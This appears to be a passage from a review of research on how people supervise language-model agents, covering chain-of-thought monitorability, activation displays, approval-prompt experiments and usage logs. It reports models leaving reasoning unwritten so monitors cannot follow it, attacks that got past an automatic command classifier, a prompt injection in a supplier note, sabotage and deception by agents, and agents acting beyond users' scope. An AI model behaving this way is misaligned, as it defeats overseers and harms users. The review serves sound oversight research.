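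*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reviews earlier work in which seeing a model's reasoning, when it was correct, made people trust the model more, feel more confident in their decisions and become more willing to take its advice. But their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's output, and less on how good the reasoning was. Explanations that didn't reflect the model's actual process also increased trust. If an update made an agent's reasoning careless but left its conclusions plausible, readers like these might not notice.

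The format of the reasoning may matter. In another study that Karny and colleagues cite, people who could explore and edit the reasoning as a diagram became more aware of its assumptions. An editable list of assumptions might work better for the developer than three pages of reasoning, because she could strike out "the refund code is unaffected" before the agent acted on it.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

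Even a careful reader depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines two abilities that could undermine this. A model that can solve problems without any written reasoning can leave important steps out of the text, and a model that can control what its written reasoning contains can shape what its overseers read.

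Wang and colleagues found that models become better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and lowering it is a main aim of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture also make it better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well overseers can monitor a model, but they still expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

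draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles further evidence for the link with perplexity and urges the leading companies to publish figures on it. Tests of new models before their release point the same way: Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

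An improvement in an agent could remove a clue its supervisor relied on. Suppose the old version always wrote a paragraph about possible time zone errors before it edited a date, and the supervisor had learned to check those edits. The new version works out dates without writing anything about them. It may be better at dates, or it may make the same mistakes without the paragraph that prompted her to check.

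The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models harder to monitor, in one case by compressing it, and the extra stage improved monitoring in all three. In models without such damage, the extra stage improved predictions of unsafe responses. AI monitors and other automatic tools made those predictions, and reasoning can be informative to a program without being clear to a person.

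Many users never see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI's reasoning models provided summaries and a count of the tokens used, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's models could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and several, including Fable and Mythos, returned nothing by default. Summarising is another step at which information can be lost, and a new default can remove a source of information even when the agent itself stays the same.

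Asking the agent why it did something doesn't solve these problems, because its answer may not reflect the actual cause either. Questions about facts are safer because the developer can check the answers. If she asks which tests ran, she can compare the answer with the log, but she has no similar record of the agent's reasons.

### Displaying a model's internal state

Karny and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab showed people measurements from inside a model, to avoid relying on the text it writes. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Earlier research suggests that a trait such as empathy corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and measured six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

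They computed each score as follows:

1. They wrote five pairs of instructions for each trait, one telling the model to show the trait and the other to show its opposite, and had the model answer 40 questions under each instruction.
2. Another AI model checked the answers, and they discarded those that didn't show the intended trait clearly enough.
3. They averaged the activations for the answers that showed the trait and subtracted the average for the opposite answers. The result is the trait's vector, v.
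4. During a conversation, they recorded the activations, a, at the end of each message from the user, just before the model replied.
5. They calculated how much of the trait's vector those activations contained:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If v is (3, 4) and a is (3, −1), then a · v is 9 − 4 = 5, and ‖v‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. The score is 5/25 = 0.2, so the activations contain a fifth of the trait's vector. The researchers then rescaled the scores, using the extremes found in simulated conversations, so that users could compare traits.

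To check the scores, the researchers had an AI model write instructions for each trait at ten levels of strength. The scores followed the intended levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. Three people also rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point out of ten on average.

In the study, 246 participants each held two ten-minute conversations, one with a plain assistant and one with a chatbot willing to play any role. Before each conversation, they read the chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. Afterwards, they rated how it had behaved. Nobody saw a chart of the chatbot's traits in the first conversation. In the second, 81 people had no chart, 85 saw a chart of the trait scores implied by the instructions alone, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message. The updating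 chart also showed each trait's history and highlighted the trait that had just changed most.

Without a display, people judged the chatbot inaccurately, and talking to it didn't help. On a scale from −1 to 1, their typical error in the first conversation was about 0.6 before they chatted and slightly larger afterwards. In the second conversation, people with either display came closer to the chatbot's average scores than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. People with the updating chart did better than those with the fixed chart by 0.32 standard deviations, and both effects are modest. With an effect of 0.36, a randomly chosen person with a display would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. Most of the benefit came with the role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour varied more.

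The displays also seemed to limit overconfidence. Over the study, people who never saw a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, although they did not get detectably better at it. People who saw a display did not become more confident.

An agent's current state often matters more to a supervisor than its average, but the evidence on how well people judge the current state is less encouraging. The updating chart had no detectable advantage over the fixed one when the researchers compared people's ratings with the scores at the end of the conversation. The researchers had asked people to rate the chatbot without specifying a moment, so the study didn't directly test awareness of its current state.

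The study's measure of accuracy is a more serious problem. A rating counted as accurate if it matched the scores shown on the displays. Karny and colleagues argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to combine many turns into one judgement. But someone who remembered roughly what the chart had shown would still have an advantage, even if the scores were a poor guide to how the chatbot behaved.

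One participant, for example, asked a chatbot for advice on making friends, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Its empathy score had been negative at every turn. The participant had looked at the updating chart but said "it didn't sway my behavior". The study counts the participant's rating as the largest possible error on that trait. But the replies did read as supportive, and without independent ratings of the conversation, nobody can tell whether the participant missed something or the score was wrong.

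A participant with the fixed chart had the opposite problem. This person relied on the chart when rating the assistant and judged it mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as predicted beforehand, although the assistant had scored strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns. Another participant with this chart noticed that the chatbot seemed "incredibly robotic and uncaring" while the chart still showed mild empathy, and trusted the conversation instead. A display that doesn't update can become as outdated as a person's mental model, and may look more authoritative.

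The researchers tested one small model in short conversations, on traits that matter mainly for chatbots used for company or advice. The display was least responsive for sycophancy, the trait that OpenAI's tests missed in 2025. When simulated users tried to make the plain assistant sycophantic, the score moved by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy. A supervisor of a coding agent would want to see other traits, such as thoroughness or willingness to take risks, and the study does not show whether those have equally clear directions.

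The method could in principle reveal something that isn't apparent from an agent's messages. The score depends on everything the model has read, so a new hidden instruction might change the score before the agent writes anything. But the vendor would have to provide the measurements, since users of closed models can't see the activations. The vendor would also have to compute new vectors whenever it replaced the model, because the old ones might no longer mean the same thing.

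## Experiments with people supervising language-model agents

A supervisor who misunderstands an agent's messages can still prevent harm by stopping the harmful action. Most experiments with agents therefore measure decisions, such as whether people refuse a dangerous command or reject a wrong answer. Only a few also test what people understood.

### One dangerous command among safe ones

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic, which wanted to know whether an automatic check could replace most of Claude Code's approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed,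 so approving it did no damage.

143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier that reviews each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on.

The testers added very little to the check, and mostly noticed dangers that software could recognise too. They refused only six of the 116 commands the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16.

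The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from complacency, since every earlier prompt had been harmless, and a vigilance decrement may have added to it. The fall could also be partly due to which testers saw the command late. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap. If it based this on elapsed time, people who approved without reading would have got through more prompts by then, and the 5% would partly reflect careless testers instead of the effect of a long session.

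Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The testers also had no code, customers or reputation of their own at stake. Someone who saw that the command was dangerous might have approved it anyway, because a test environment is easy to rebuild. Nobody asked the testers what the command would do, so the experiment can't show whether a tester who approved it had recognised the danger or never read the command. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its check would have blocked in this experiment.

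Even so, a low refusal rate fits other evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday work. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

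Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, a change that supervisors had to notice. Previously, a developer who saw no prompt could assume that the agent had not tried a restricted command. Under the new default, the check may have allowed one. Anthropic also strengthened the check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

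### Limits that nobody wrote down

Anthropic's testers saw commands that were dangerous no matter who had asked for them. Many other harmful actions are wrong only because they go against what the user wanted. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the automatic checker approves.

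Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents on 128 software operations tasks and recorded which actions each agent's checker approved or blocked. Claude Code's checker wrongly approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and none blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

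These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 89%. The tasks were ambiguous by design, and 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have known them. When the researchers added the rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the share wrongly approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrongful blocks also fell. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But these rules were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user would probably forget some.

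The tests also show that an automatic supervisor can be inconsistent. Across three rounds of decisions on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16. Giving it a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, cut the misses from 10 to 1, but only because that model refused every request that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134, so counting only misses would make the update look like a great improvement.

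A person has one clear advantage over these checkers because she knows whose files she meant the agent to delete. This only helps if she notices that the agent is about to delete someone else's.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

A person supervising an agent may need information from several steps earlier to judge a request. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice records into a file. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the approval request shows no sign of a problem.

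Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four prompts for cases like this one. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each prompt, each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The researchers also tested whether the volunteers understood what they were deciding.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
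|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 s |

People became somewhat more reluctant to approve anything, but approvals of unsafe actions fell by 31 percentage points and approvals of safe ones by only 6. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last prompt cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either display.

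Hossain and colleagues measured comprehension, which is level 2 of situation awareness, directly instead of asking people how aware they felt. The prompts that people understood better also had fewer unsafe approvals. The display may suit agents that change, because its facts come from a separate record of what the agent did, which would stay the same even if an update made the agent's own summaries vaguer.

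Real supervisors would probably do worse. These volunteers knew that reviewing was their job, and half the requests were unsafe. That may be why they refused 45% of unsafe actions even with the plainest prompt, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. Better prompts also take longer to review. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 more minutes on them with the last display than with the first, nearly all of it on safe actions.

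### Asking people to set the rules

If written rules help automatic checkers so much, people could write their own in advance. Yan (2026) tried this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

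One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60% of the overreach. For a second group, a model selected the actions that needed a person's approval, and people blocked 54%. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. It blocked 40%.

The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they set, which only postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan's data don't establish why, but people who had set rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, since the last recruits all went into the group with rules. By contrast, the rules that Yang and colleagues added to their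 requests specified what the agent could touch.

The second group's result suggests that people can't be relied on to reject the overreach actions a model flags. The model correctly referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved 46% of these. They saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but there was no sign that this made them more careful.

Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. In the group that saw every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it. An approval rate therefore counts both people who missed the overreach and people who didn't mind it. Participants reported high control in all three designs, and their ratings of how well they understood the assistant did not differ reliably between designs.

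### Checking work after the agent has finished

Many supervisors review only the result of an agent's work, without watching it act. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this kind of review with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

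In the first study, people used the agent to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right figure.

The agent also behaved differently from one website to another, even though it had not been updated. The aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box to claim the price for local residents, and the agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. A children's museum listed all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed that the family was local. Only two participants noticed the aquarium assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Someone who had learned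 the agent's habits on the museum's site would have incorrectly predicted its behaviour on the aquarium's.

The second study compared ways of summarising an agent's finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. If an update changed one step of a familiar process, such reviewers could easily miss the change.

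*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a similar problem in people who watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs. Supervising the agent helped them avoid more of the manipulation, but their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and they reported being less aware of the manipulation.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the checklist and linked each item to its evidence. Each participant judged four finished tasks with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify an error with the new display and 271 with the old, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% with the old display (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% with the new one (37 of 48). Based on the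 published averages, participants appear to have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and to have rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new.

Confidence changed more. With the old display, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.0 out of 7 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so their doubts were some guide to which answers to check again. With the new display, the ratings were 4.7 for right answers and 4.8 for wrong ones, so the redesign seems to have removed that guide.

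One likely cause is that the display showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even when the record was wrong. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand from the agent's own record. With the refund fault, such a display would have put a green tick beside "all tests pass".

### Several agents at once

Developers increasingly run several coding agents side by side, which leaves less attention for each. Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built ParallelPilot, a tool that helps divide the work, records each agent's session and shows all the agents on one dashboard. Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes, one with ParallelPilot and one with ordinary tools. Each project contained six jobs.

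With ParallelPilot, they finished 5.7 jobs on average instead of 4.2, and 63% more jobs per minute. They also ran about one more agent at the busiest moment. Their ratings of their own awareness rose on a seven-point scale, but not evenly:

| What developers rated | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed them | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| A clear picture of overall progress | 3.4 | 6.1 |
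| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Feeling in control of the agents | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The last two differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and the difference in knowing what each agent was working on was borderline after correcting for the number of comparisons. The dashboard seems to have helped people most with alerts and progress, and less with the understanding they would need to correct an agent's work. For example, a developer could know that three agents had finished without knowing that one of them now runs fewer tests.

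Long and colleagues did not test whether the developers' beliefs about the agents were true. The developers didn't have to review the code, and the researchers only lightly checked that each job was done, so faster work could have hidden more faults. Language models wrote the dashboard's summaries and flagged sessions that might need attention. An update to those models could change what the developer sees even if the coding agents stayed the same.

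Established questionnaires have a related weakness. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula for the most popular one, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique:

score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

People rate all three parts themselves. If a dashboard makes the work feel less demanding, the score rises even when understanding stays the same. Long and colleagues used their own questions instead of this formula, but the developers reported that tracking the agents took much less effort with ParallelPilot, and this may have affected their ratings of awareness.

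### Five weeks with one teammate

All of these experiments took place in single sessions, so they can't show how people's judgements track an agent over time. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 teams of undergraduates who worked with the same AI teammate once a week for five weeks. The teammate joined each team's chat for about ten minutes, and a set of triggers determined when it wrote. In nine teams, it challenged ideas the group had agreed on too quickly, and in the other eight it encouraged quieter members to take part.

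After each session, students rated how helpful the teammate had been. Within a team, ratings were higher in weeks when the teammate wrote more. Students' trust in AI before the course predicted neither their first ratings nor how the ratings changed. The researchers found no evidence that earlier impressions carried over to the next session once they accounted for what the teammate did that week.

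These students seem to have judged the teammate afresh each week, which is encouraging because trust often lags behind a machine's performance, as it did in the betting game. Perhaps the week between sessions made that easier, or perhaps people change a helpfulness rating more easily than a habit of reliance. The analysis covered only four sessions, so it could have missed a modest carry-over.

A student could rate the teammate accurately without any situation awareness. She might rate it as less helpful because it had said little that week, even if she didn't know why it was quiet or what it would do next. How much an agent writes is also a poor sign of its quality, as the experiments with longer explanations showed.

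The ratings were incomplete even as a measure of the teammate's value. Students found the encouraging version less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". Yet teams that worked with it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher by the end. The researchers can't tell whether the teammate helped those teams or whether they grew closer by coping with it.

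After the first session, the researchers loosened the teammate's instructions and gave it a new system for deciding when to write. They made this change for every team at once, so no group kept the original version for comparison. They don't report whether any student noticed. At the end of the course, most students could correctly identify the role their teammate had played, but that role had not changed.

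### Testing awareness across a change

No known experiment with language-model agents has both tested supervisors' awareness directly and deliberately changed the agent partway through to see whether they noticed. Hossain and colleagues tested comprehension without changing the agent. Nixon and colleagues did change it, but they collected ratings instead of testing awareness directly.

SAGAT would be a suitable measure, and researchers who study robots already use it. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised unmanned ground vehicles and answered a version of the SAGAT questions about each vehicle five times in every trial. An experiment with coding agents could question developers in the same way and change the agent's test instructions halfway through for a random half of them.

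Asking supervisors to explain a failure afterwards would be easier, but might measure a different skill from supervising an agent while it works. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested both skills in AI models that supervised other AI agents. One of the best models at diagnosing a failed run afterwards was the weakest of five at preventing failures during the run. The same may not be true of people, but a researcher would have to check before using explanations given afterwards to measure live supervision.

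Such an experiment would also need many participants, because each person can be surprised only once. After one unannounced change, people will look for the next. If 14% of supervisors noticed a change by themselves and a short notice raised that to 20%, the experiment would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual sample-size formula. Anthropic's experiment was nearly that large, but most of the others had between 12 and 113 participants.

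## Usage logs and interviews from everyday supervision of agents

Unlike single-session experiments, usage logs cover months of ordinary work, in which people supervise agents on their own projects and are affected by the results. Interviews and surveys show what those people think they are doing. Vendors kept changing the agents during those months, so this evidence might also show whether supervisors noticed the changes.

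### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 previous sessions.

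Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

After hundreds of harmless actions, people may have stopped checking, as the research on complacency predicts, and now step in only when something has visibly gone wrong. Anthropic leans towards a different explanation, that experienced users stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. In its view, people can oversee an agent effectively without approving each action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

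The averages fit both readings. Suppose people interrupted only in sessions with automatic approval, because in other sessions they could refuse an action at the prompt. If the sessions with automatic approval had a proportional share of turns, new users would have interrupted 25% of their automatically approved turns (5/20), and experienced users about 22% (9/40). Interruptions would then have nearly doubled because automatic approval doubled, without anyone watching more closely.

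The reasons for interrupting are also inconclusive. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input however well users were watching.

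To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know which turns were faulty. Two supervisors might each oversee 100 turns, 10 of them faulty, and interrupt 9. If one stops eight faulty turns and one sound one, while the other stops one faulty turn and eight sound ones, their interruption rates are the same but only the first is watching effectively. Researchers would also have to follow the same people over time and compare their interruptions within each approval setting.

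The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 reached different users on different dates, so they offer a natural test of whether experienced users were watching for trouble. If they were, they should have begun to interrupt more often soon after a fault reached them, while unaffected users interrupted about as often as before. Anthropic has the kind of records required to make this comparison.

A third possibility is that few individuals changed at all. The logs cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day and may have been unusual from the start. For example, if 80 of 100 new users approve automatically in 15% of their sessions and the other 20 do so in 40%, the average is 20%. If only those 20 reach 750 sessions, the average rises to 40% even though nobody's habits have changed.

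The logs offer limited evidence of how supervisors respond when an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff appropriately relied more on the agent as it improved, but a better agent also makes fewer mistakes to correct, and staff probably hear more about new versions than customers do.

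The longest turns are the other hint. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. We would expect this if trust had inertia, so that people gave an agent more freedom gradually after it improved. But a faster new model also shortens turns, which could hide a sudden change in what people let it do.

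### Few refused commands and many rejected plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many actions never reach a prompt, because a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts, and almost half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

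A 97% approval rate could come from careful supervision. If only 2% of the requested actions were harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 98%. The experiment in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command is a stronger reason to doubt that supervisors are careful.

Plans may get more scrutiny because they give people more to judge. A plan sets out several steps and shows how the agent understood the task, so a supervisor can compare it with what she wanted. A single command shows little of this, and refusing it delays work already under way. But some people who ask for a plan have already decided to review it, and they may reject it only because they want to add something. The 39% therefore includes much besides caught errors.

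A plan also helps someone oversee a changed agent only if the change is visible in it. The online shop's developer might have approved a plan ending in "run the tests" both before and after the weekend update, because the wording would have fitted either version of the agent.

Anthropic also had an AI model check for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions where an automatic check reviewed each action. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse people are than the check. Still, serious harm sometimes gets through when a person is responsible for approval.

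### Objections after the work is done

Anthropic's figures describe its own product. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside view, using almost 18,000 coding sessions from 589 developers. The developers had installed a tool that records their work with agents, and published the records alongside their open-source code.

In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the collection, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back far more often after a turn ended, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Together, interruptions and pushback accounted for 50.2% of prompts.

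| When people could object | How often they did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Rejected 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| Before a single action | Refused 3% of permission prompts | Anthropic |
| During a turn | Interrupted 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| After a turn | Pushed back in about 46% of prompts | Baumann and colleagues |

The rows describe different groups of users, but they suggest that people object mostly to plans and results, and seldom to individual steps. The interruptions fit this pattern too. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish planning and ask to start work, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its actions overall. The software may record some rejected plans as interruptions, in which case this figure partly repeats Anthropic's finding.

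"Pushback" includes cases where users changed their minds, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the agent's work was bad. A small language model applied the labels and agreed with the researchers on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

Pushback seems to catch obvious faults, such as a broken button, better than security flaws, which can go unseen for months. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code as when people wrote more of it themselves. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed, though, and a third of all the flaws were one kind of warning about build settings, so the gap in serious flaws could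 be smaller.

The rates of interruption and pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, a period that included the weeks in March and April when Claude Code got worse for many users. Baumann and colleagues did not look for an effect of those faults, which affected only some sessions, and they had few sessions from the early months. But steady rates would be expected if most people kept correcting individual mistakes without concluding that the agent had changed.

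The collection also misses the sessions most likely to reveal a bad update, because the recording tool never publishes a session if the user gives up and discards everything the agent did. Public complaints capture some of these failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that would let them do so. Among the reports of incidents or demonstrated attacks that made the user's awareness clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% did not notice.

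Those figures probably overstate how often users notice damage, because people rarely report damage they haven't seen. Most of the unnoticed cases came from security researchers and involved stolen passwords or keys. The agents gave little warning. Of those whose reaction was clear, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

### What supervisors say about permission requests

Logs can't show what a person thought she was approving. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, mostly for 30 to 45 minutes each. They then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether the patterns from the interviews appeared more widely.

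In the survey, 73.0% of people said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, but 62.6% said they doubted whether agents do what they claim, so at least 35.6% must have given both answers. The interviewees were more modest, and almost half described partial or no understanding. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Explaining for half an hour how an agent works is harder than ticking a box, and the attempt may have shown interviewees what they didn't understand.

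Their accounts of permission prompts help to explain the 97% approval rate. Of the 107 people who answered those questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default, though people could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones.

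People also described sensible ways to decide which requests to check closely. About three quarters said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. The second habit depends on accurate expectations, and after an update a harmful action may look routine or a harmless one may look strange. The developer didn't suspect the agent because it needed no unusual permission to run fewer tests.

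In addition, 31.8% oversaw an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, although that record may no longer apply after an update. Because of time, fatigue or too much text, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning, so they could miss signs that its behaviour had changed.

A supervisor's own decisions can make an agent harder to follow. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and she could not tell whether its new approach, which may have been acceptable, respected her earlier refusals. Each refusal ruled out an action, but she did not know what the agent would do instead, so she became less able to project its next steps just when she was trying to take control.

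### Careful review of code, but not of actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, compared how the same people handle code and commands. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, recruiting them through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. They received 583 submissions but discarded most as incomplete, duplicated or suspiciously fast.

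About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of passwords. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer can therefore review an agent's code carefully and know little about what the agent did to produce it.

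Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavier users probably hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The result offers little support for relying on general warnings.

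Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent, which is also Anthropic's explanation for its logs. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but the researchers did not test whether these were the same people who approved actions without close review. Only 20% kept or checked a log of the agent's actions, which would let a developer find out later what she had missed.

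How much freedom people gave their agents depended more on the person than on the kind of work. Stable differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic's experienced users differed from other users from the start. It also means that a harmful update could affect two colleagues very differently if one reviews everything and the other almost nothing.

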